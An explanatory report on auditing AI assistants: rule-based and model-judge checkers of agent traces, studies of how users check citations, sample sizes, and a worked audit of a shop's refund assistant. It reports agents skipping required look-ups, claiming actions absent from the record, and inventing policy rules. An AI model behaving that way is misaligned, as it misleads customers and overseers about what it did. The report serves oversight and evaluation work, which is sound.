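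The same rules did less well on recorded runs, catching about 75% of the 5,435 that had broken a procedure. Xiao and colleagues attribute almost all of the misses to gaps in the rules, since the program hardly ever misread the record. False alarms were rare, occurring in under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models recorded.

Some instructions don't translate into rules about tool calls. For another benchmark, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules and left out any that needed facts from the database. A rule can also be easy to check but matter little. The policies in that benchmark forbid sending the customer text and calling a tool in the same turn, and 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's otherwise successful runs broke this rule. With the rule included, the model completed no task cleanly in all four attempts. Without it, the model did so for 19% to 59% of tasks, depending on the subject area. An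 auditor should therefore report violations rule by rule, because a single total can mix a formatting slip with an unauthorised refund.

### Writing the rules

Writing rules by hand is practical for a five-step procedure but slow for a 50-page manual. A language model can draft them, though it may misread the manual. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by having a model separately produce a list of checks for a particular task, such as "a stock query comes before a purchase order", and a formal description of which actions the manual allows in which circumstances. A program called a solver then searches for a sequence of calls that satisfies one but breaks the other.

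For example, suppose the drafted checks for the refund desk require a date query but don't require it to come before the approval, while the formal description has the order right. The solver would produce a sequence in which the assistant approves the refund before looking up the date. This shows that one of the drafts is wrong, and a model then proposes a repair.

Of 703 tasks drafted in six areas, Anand and colleagues kept 285 whose checks passed this process and a human inspection. The method would miss a misreading that appeared in both drafts, but they found no such case when they inspected the tasks that had passed. The solver also considered only sequences of up to 16 calls.

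They then ran six models on these tasks. Missing calls accounted for 76% of the 10,895 failed checks, so checking only whether each required call was made would catch a large share of violations. Weaker models also tended to change a record before looking anything up.

### Judges that read the trace

A language model used as a judge can apply instructions that are hard to turn into rules. Mohammadi tested such judges on a simulated refund desk. The agent at the desk has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the item's refund policy and confirm eligibility. It must then pay the exact amount or escalate the case before replying. The test had 100 correct runs and 300 with one planted fault each, such as a skipped eligibility check or an invented promise in the reply.

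| Checker | Faults caught | Correct runs flagged | Invented promises caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 50 |
| 14-billion-weight model, sees only the request and reply | 61% | 33 of 100 | 25 of 50 |
| Same model, sees every step and checks each one | 86% | 0 of 100 | 9 of 50 |
| 8-billion-weight model, sees every step and checks each one | 99% | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 |

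The smaller model looks best in the first column, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its verdicts were useless. This is why Mohammadi recommends comparing each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of matching correct runs flagged}.$$

A judge that flags everything gets a $\Delta$ of zero.

The judge that saw only the reply had the same problem in a less obvious form. Four of the six fault types left the reply exactly as it was in the correct run. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often, so its $\Delta$ was zero for all four. No judge can do better from the reply alone, because the reply is identical in both cases. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that ran the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26%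 of the same faults.

The 14-billion-weight model did much better when it could see the steps and was told to check each one, catching all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. The instruction mattered too, because when the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its $\Delta$ on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

The judge's weakness was catching invented promises. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, which appeared in no record. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. Of the nine invented promises it did catch, eight had the same wording, about a goodwill voucher in euros. A shop therefore needs a separate check of the reply, by a verifier that can also see the trace.

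The judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs. This is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags would be wrong.

Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. Mohammadi had a model run 60 cases itself. The rules and a check of the outcome found 13 failures, and in all of them the model had stopped too early. The judge that checked each step caught only 6. Several of the failures it missed ended with a reply that read like a proper resolution.

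People and model judges also disagree about more complicated traces. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) had human reviewers and a model judge examine 225 traces from agents doing industrial maintenance work. The researchers counted it as a "procedural hallucination" when an agent skipped, reordered or invented a required step, or claimed a step that the trace doesn't contain. Procedural hallucinations made up 38.5% of the failures they identified. The human reviewers found some kind of hallucination in 68% of traces and the judge in 79%, and their agreement was only 0.456, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

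For the refund desk, fixed rules should decide anything that depends on a call, an order number, a date or an amount. They cost little to run, give the same result every time, and can stop a bad refund before the money goes out. A model judge can then read the traces for problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an agent that queries the same order twice and never opens the policy. In Mohammadi's test, the fixed rules missed all 50 faults of that kind, and the judge caught them all. A strict rule on the sequence of calls would also have caught them, but it flagged 27 of the 47 real cases that had passed the other checks, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once.

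### Instructions that no test reaches

A clean audit shows only that the assistant followed the parts of the procedure that came up. If all the test customers ask for less than £50 within 14 days, the assistant never has to refuse a late request or pass a large one to a manager, so it could have a perfect record even if it would get both wrong.

In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) measured how common this is. They split 202 skills into 4,283 instructions of the form "When X, the agent shall Y". An instruction counts as covered if situation X arose during a run. The agent then passes if it did Y and fails otherwise. A bare statement by the agent that it complied doesn't count as evidence.

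Across five combinations of agent and model, runs on a public benchmark covered only 39% to 46% of a skill's instructions on average. Successful runs covered somewhat more than failed ones, but even in successful runs the agents broke about 27% of the instructions that applied. Agents can therefore score well on a benchmark with a skill they have never fully used and don't fully follow.

A model judge assigned these labels after being checked against human labels on 359 cases. Two people agreed with each other on 95.5% of those cases, and the judge agreed with them on 81.9%. The judge's errors could shift the coverage figures by several points, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

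Tan and colleagues also revised the skills for tasks that an agent had failed, giving more emphasis to the instructions it had broken. They added no new information. On average, 16% of attempts at these tasks then succeeded. Some might have succeeded on another try with the original skill, so the added emphasis can't be assumed to explain all of these successes.

The shop can write its own instructions in the same form and make sure that each one comes up in a test:

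| When | The assistant shall | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| The purchase is more than 14 days old | Refuse | Purchases 14 and 15 days old |
| The database shows an earlier refund | Follow the shop's rule for repeat claims | An order that the shop has already refunded |
| The refund is over £50 | Pass it to a manager | Requests for £50 and £51 |

Writing the second row exposes a gap in step 4, which requires the assistant to check for earlier refunds but doesn't specify what to do if it finds one. The owner has to add that instruction before the test can show whether the assistant follows the procedure.

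### Methods that leave no tool calls

Many methods consist mostly of reading and judgement. Suppose the shop interviews 12 customers about returns and asks a model to analyse the transcripts by labelling the relevant passages, grouping the labels into themes, and looking for passages that contradict each theme. The model can do all of this without calling a tool, or it can skip every step and still write a plausible report that customers want faster refunds. In either case, ContrAgent's rules would have little to apply to, and Anand and colleagues restrict MANTRA to agents that use tools.

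The builder can create a record by requiring written output from each step, much as the server in *One Step at a Time* requires a report before it releases the next step. A person then rates these outputs against a fidelity checklist, which lists what someone following the method would have done.

| Step | Written product | Checklist item |
|---|---|---|
| Label passages | A table of labels, each with an exact quotation and line number | When a customer describes a problem with a return, the table includes the passage |
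| Group labels into themes | A list of the labels under each theme | When a theme appears in the report, labels from at least three interviews support it |
| Look for contradictions | The passages that don't fit each theme | When a passage contradicts a theme, the report mentions it |

Software can do part of the rating by confirming that each quotation is in the transcript and that all 12 interviews appear in the table. A reader has to judge whether a passage contradicts a theme.

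Raters should mark each item as met, not met or not applicable, and the score is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{met}}{\text{met} + \text{not met}}.$$

If 15 of 20 items apply and the model meets 12, its fidelity is 80%. The five items that never applied belong in the report too, since nobody knows how the model would have handled them.

A model could still choose themes first and then pick quotations to match. Releasing the steps one at a time makes this harder, because the model has to submit its table of labels before it receives the instruction to find themes. The builder can also rerun the analysis with transcripts in which customers complain about something other than slow refunds. If the report still lists faster refunds as a theme, that theme didn't come from the interviews.

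Similarly, a model marking an essay should give a score and a quotation for each criterion before it gives a total, and software can check the addition. The model might still choose the total first and then pick scores that add up to it. To test this, a teacher can delete the paragraph that earned the marks for use of evidence and submit the essay again. The score for evidence should fall, and the score for spelling should stay about the same.

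In counselling, the conversation is the record. Psychotherapy researchers have long had trained raters listen to sessions and score whether the therapist delivered the treatment as its manual describes. Raters can score a chat assistant's transcripts the same way, using items such as "When the client mentions self-harm, the assistant asks whether they are in immediate danger." Self-harm may never come up in ordinary conversations, so the test needs simulated clients who mention it.

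Items like that are fairly concrete. An item such as "The assistant reflects the client's feelings accurately" is much more open to interpretation, and raters will probably agree on it less often than the 95.5% in Tan's study, where items covered matters such as whether a spreadsheet used formulas. An item on which two independent raters keep disagreeing needs rewriting. Even a perfect fidelity score shows only that the assistant kept to the manual. Judging whether clients get better requires evidence about the clients.

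## How people check answers, and how to run an audit

Most people who use chat assistants don't open the sources behind an answer, and a citation can make them trust the answer a little more whether or not they open it. A shop therefore can't count on customers to notice when its refund assistant gives the wrong time limit. It has to check a sample of the assistant's answers itself, and the size of that sample limits what it can conclude.

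### How often people open the source

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The request did not mention the references. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked the references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the most activity, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5 and stayed high even for systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen.

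Twelve students is a very small group, and the systems date from July 2025. Some answers were also easy to judge without a source, such as those about why leaves change colour in the fall.

A larger experiment found even less checking. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own in March 2024. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had one. Hovering revealed the web address, so participants who hovered may still not have read the page.

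Professionals also skip checks. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 94 researchers and found that 41.5% paste reference entries into their papers without checking them. Most respondents get their entries from Google Scholar rather than a chatbot, which makes this less reckless. More worryingly, 13 of the 75 who used AI tools cite AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 23 don't check references thoroughly, though with so few reviewers the true share could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

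These researchers knew about the risk, since 77% called invented references a major problem or a crisis. The work of checking probably explains more. Xu's team needed 16 people and about a month to verify 2,530 suspicious references by hand.

### Whether citations raise trust regardless of quality

Ding and colleagues also varied the citations. Each participant's answers came with no citations, one or five, and the links were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers with citations got higher ratings, but five citations did no better than one. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When they had looked at a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

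The effect was small. The published statistics imply that the number of citations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Users in *Search Arena* (2025) seemed less able to tell good citations from bad. In a statistical model of their preferences, irrelevant citations were associated with users liking an answer more, almost as strongly as supporting citations were (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect.

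Another study suggests that people do respond to the quality of sources when they look at them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched people answer factual questions with ChatGPT and found that participants relied less on its wrong answers when the sources contained helpful information.

Differences in the kind of bad citation may explain much of the disagreement. Readers can often spot a random link from its address, but the irrelevant citations in *Search Arena* included sources on loosely related subjects, which readers have to open to rule out. The refund assistant's errors are likely to be similarly hard to spot. If it cites step 5 for an invented payment time, the link leads to the right document and even to a step about refunds.

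A customer can also doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and follow it anyway. Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey reviewed existing research on how consumers handle invented advice (described in Analysis Group, 2026). They separate scepticism, verification and reliance, which they say researchers often confuse. Their review gives no new figure for how many consumers check.

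In *When Hallucinations Travel*, 295 people chose a medication after reading standard information and a chatbot's reply containing false claims. The more serious the false claims, the more they changed how participants understood one of the risks. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people relied too much on a chatbot even when they could check its facts. Those who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. A warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong, which is a risk for a shop that wants its assistant to sound friendly.

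### Displays that help people find errors

ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM link statements to their sources but don't indicate which statements most need checking, as *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out. Researchers have tried several ways to give readers more help, but few have measured whether readers then catch more errors.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They gave 162 people AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

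| What people could see | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| A model's explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% |

People with the explanation worked fastest and missed most of the errors. They detected fewer errors than people with the full article, by 1.18 standard deviations, and fewer than people with the passages, by 1.78. Both differences are very large by the usual standards. Overall accuracy differed little (86%, 83% and 81%, in the order of the table) because most answers were right and the explanation group accepted nearly every answer. People with the passages caught slightly more errors than people with the full article, partly because they rejected more answers, both right and wrong.

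The explanations were unusually one-sided because Irons and colleagues had prompted the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. Participants, however, were told that a different AI would check the answer. A model asked for a neutral verdict might do less harm. Irons and colleagues also excluded articles on which people hadn't opened the supporting material, so the detection rates apply to people who check, which most customers won't do.

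Marking doubtful text seems to help too. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* that people relied too much on an AI search tool when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped people detect the tool's errors and make better decisions.

The evidence for more elaborate displays is mainly about engagement. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, built a display that shows a citation in stages. The reader clicks a sentence, and the software splits it into claims, counts the passages for and against each one, and opens the source at the right place. Fifteen students, mostly doctoral and medical, reviewed one claim with this display and another with a tool that answers questions about papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory. A grader who didn't know which display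 they had used scored the revisions for factual correctness. The average was 4.13 with the new display and 3.07 with the other tool.

The students also recalled 51% of a list of evidence, compared with 17%, although the researchers had drawn the list from the new display. So the display led to closer reading and better corrections. But the students knew which claim to examine, and the experiment had no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether the display helps people notice mistakes they aren't looking for.

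More caution doesn't always change what people do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, showed 26 NASA researchers which claims in an answer had support and which findings the answer had left out. The researchers' trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22 when they had ordinary citations, a drop of 0.44 standard deviations. Yet they edited the AI-written drafts no more heavily. The study measured editing by counting changed words, so correcting one false number would barely affect the result, and it didn't count how many errors the researchers caught.

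*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, which fills in tables of data from scientific papers. It marks how closely each entry matches the wording of the source and can show the three most relevant paragraphs. In three of four projects, scientists corrected a smaller share of entries in later rounds, after the model had received examples of their corrections. The model may have improved, or the scientists may have become less careful, and nobody counted the remaining errors. An entry can also match the source's wording closely but differ in meaning, for example by counting a 14-day period from delivery instead of purchase.

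When staff check the refund assistant's replies, it makes sense to show them the exact text of the cited step beside each claim. Showing them a second model's argument that the reply is correct may do more harm than good.

### What a chat user can test

Someone who has uploaded a file to a chat assistant can run three checks without any technical access.

The quickest check is to ask the model for the exact sentence behind each claim and then search the file for it. Searching for five or six distinctive words works best, because line breaks and hyphens in a PDF can hide a match. If the words aren't there, the claim has no support yet. If they are, the user still has to read the surrounding sentences, because the next one may be an exception, such as "This does not apply to clearance items."

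The user can also ask trap questions about ordinary-sounding details that the file doesn't contain, and mix them with questions whose answers are in the file. Without the answerable questions, an assistant that declines everything would look perfect.

Repeating a question in new chats reveals answers that depend on chance. Ouyang and Narechania asked each of 30 questions five times in new chats on all nine systems. Claude gave ten references every time, while the number from DeepSeek varied the most. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites a study of Google search that found a 33% inconsistency rate in whether an AI-written overview appeared for the same query.

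Consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, a shop's AI assistant that has learned a 30-day return period from other shops may give that figure in every chat, even if its own shop's policy is different. *SpanUQ* (2026) compared repeated answers from the model Qwen3-14B with people's judgements of 2,000 statements. Of the 291 statements that varied most between answers, 78% were wrong, so inconsistency is a good reason to suspect an error. But about 9% of the stable statements, which were far more numerous, were also wrong. Looking only for inconsistency would have missed roughly 150 of the 370 errors.

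None of these checks can show a chat user whether the assistant looked up the purchase date.

### What a builder can add

A builder can write a fixed set of questions and reuse it after every change. Before seeing any of the assistant's replies, the builder should write the answers from the documents and record the sentence that settles each one, because a plausible reply can influence what the builder accepts as correct. The set needs questions that depend on two passages, questions the documents don't answer, and questions worded the way customers who misunderstand the policy would ask them.

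The builder then runs the same questions with the files removed. Suppose the assistant gets 36 of 40 right with the files, and 15 of those 36 right without them. Its correct answers to those 15 are no evidence that it reads the files. The builder can replace those questions with ones about details specific to the shop, or use an altered-document test. Any question that the assistant gets right without the files but wrong with them is worth checking, because the search may be returning a misleading passage.

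If the builder rewrites the instructions until all 40 answers are right, the score is evidence only that the assistant can handle those 40 questions. A second set of questions that is never used to adjust the instructions gives a fairer result.

### What an auditor can add

An auditor with traces can judge every case twice, once for whether the reply has support and once for whether the assistant followed the method. Automatic rules can check the traces for the second judgment, which leaves people more time to judge the replies.

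First, though, the auditor should check that the log is complete. One way is to send a request that is certain to trigger a look-up, confirm in the database's records that the query arrived, and look for the same query in the log. If it isn't there, other look-ups that seem to be missing may have happened without being logged.

The auditor can also sample real conversations. Picking them by random case number is better than starting with complaints, because a customer who wrongly gets a refund has no reason to complain.

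### How many cases to test

If the assistant fails a share $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ independent cases all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 60 cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5%. An assistant that fails more than 5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 60 cases without a failure. To lower the limit to 1%, the shop needs about 300 cases with no failures, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000.

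| Failures found | Highest plausible rate, 60 cases | Highest plausible rate, 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% |

The cases have to be independent. Asking 20 questions three times each produces 60 replies, but if the assistant always passes or always fails a given question, the repeats add no information and the limit is the one for 20 cases, about 14%. To estimate an overall failure rate, it is better to ask 60 different questions once each. Repeats are useful for checking how stable a particular answer is.

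### Random cases and hard cases

A random sample of cases shows how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, but it can miss rare situations. If one customer in 50 has already had a refund on the same order, a random sample of 60 has about a 30% chance of including no such customer. The shop would then not see how its assistant handles the situation most likely to cost it money.

The builder can fill that gap with hard cases: requests on either side of each limit, customers who misremember their purchase date, and any request that has caused trouble before. Because the builder chose these cases to be difficult, their failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, and combining the two groups gives a percentage that is accurate for neither.

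If the shop knows how common a hard case is, it can weight the results. Suppose the assistant fails 30% of the hard cases and 1% of the rest, and hard cases make up 2% of its work. The overall rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 0.016,$$

or about 1.6%. Those few hard cases account for more than a third of all the failures.

### Two people to judge the replies

Two people should judge each reply separately and then compare their verdicts. In *SpanUQ*, only one person judged each of the 2,000 statements, so nobody could tell how many judgements were wrong. But *SpanUQ* sensibly required every judgement to have a source outside the model's own response. The equivalent at the refund desk is to make each rater point to the step that supports the claim.

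This rule helps people who know the subject well. Some participants in *Trust Me on This* (2026) dismissed or overlooked explanations when they felt confident in what they already knew. An experienced employee might approve a rule about original packaging because it sounds like something the shop would say. Raters also need written instructions, which even professional reviewers may lack. One reviewer interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) had "no impression" of any specific guidelines for reviewing citations.

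The share of replies on which raters agree can look better than it is, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{a-e}{1-e},$$

where $a$ is the share of verdicts that match and $e$ the share that would match by chance. In *SpanUQ*, people and the repetition method agreed on 89.4% of statements. Both called most statements correct, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance alone, and kappa was only 0.618.

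### When to repeat the audit

An audit result applies to the model, instructions and files that the auditor tested. The shop should repeat the audit after changing any of these, the search settings or the tools. A provider can also update the model behind a product without any action by the shop, so a weekly run of perhaps 20 questions is worthwhile.

Comparing totals is a weak way to detect a decline. Suppose the old version passes all 60 cases and the new one fails three. If the two versions were equally good, all three failures would still come from the new one about 12% of the time. Running each of the three failed cases ten times on both versions is more informative. If the old version passes one of them every time and the new version fails it seven times, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

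### An audit of the refund assistant

Suppose the owner has filled the gap in step 4 of the procedure, so any order with an earlier refund now goes to staff. Before testing, the owner and the auditor write down two conditions. The assistant must never approve or refuse a refund without looking up the purchase date. The audit must also show, at 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of ordinary replies contain an unsupported claim.

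The auditor makes a copy of the assistant, connects it to a test database, and enters 60 randomly chosen customer messages from the past month, each in a new chat. The auditor also writes 40 hard cases. Two staff members judge all 100 replies against the procedure, while a program tests the traces. If each reply has five claims and each claim takes 33 seconds to check, as with the passages in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, each rater needs about four and a half hours.

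The raters agree on 94 replies, but kappa is only 0.47, because both pass nearly everything. They both reject three replies and disagree about six. In five of the six, one rater objected to a harmless rewording. In the sixth, the assistant wrote that card refunds usually take a few days. That is true, but the procedure doesn't mention it, so the reply fails.

That reply is the only failure among the 60 random messages. Of those messages, 36 asked for a refund decision, and the traces show a date look-up in every one. The hard cases go less well:

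| Hard cases | Number | Unsupported replies | Method failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase 14 or 15 days old | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund of £50 or £51 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Order already refunded | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer says "about a month ago" | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Question the procedure doesn't cover | 10 | 3 | 0 |

In four of the "about a month ago" cases, the assistant refused a refund without looking up the purchase date. Two of the purchases were over 30 days old, so those refusals were correct. The other two were 12 days old, and those customers should have received refunds. A chat user would have seen four polite refusals that cited the correct rule. A builder checking against known answers would have caught the two wrong refusals but passed the other two. Only someone reading the traces would see that the assistant skipped the date lookup in all four.

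In all three unsupported replies, the assistant says that returned goods must be in their original packaging. The auditor removes the procedure and asks the same questions. The assistant still gives the rule, so it is almost certainly relying on remembered knowledge.

The assistant fails the audit. It broke the first condition four times, and clean results on 36 random decisions don't excuse that, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%. It also misses the second condition. One failure in 60 is only 1.7%, but the true rate could be as high as 7.7%. The assistant may well be good enough, but the sample is too small to show it.

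The builder changes the software so that it blocks any decision until the purchase date comes back, and adds an instruction to say when the procedure doesn't answer a question. For the second audit, the auditor writes new hard cases, because the builder has seen the old ones. The random sample grows to 93 new messages, the smallest number that can still meet the 5% limit if there is one failure.

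This time the assistant looks up the date in every case, including those of ten new customers with vague memories. The true failure rate for such customers could still be as high as 26%, because only ten were tested, so the block in the software is a better reason for confidence. One of the 93 random replies is unsupported, which just meets the second condition. The assistant invents a rule for one of ten new questions that the procedure doesn't cover, and with so few cases the true rate of invented rules could be as high as 39%.

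The auditor therefore passes the assistant for refund decisions up to £50, as long as the block stays in place. The auditor doesn't pass it for questions outside the procedure, so any reply that doesn't include a quoted step goes to a member of staff before the customer sees it. The verdict lasts until somebody changes the model, the instructions or the files.
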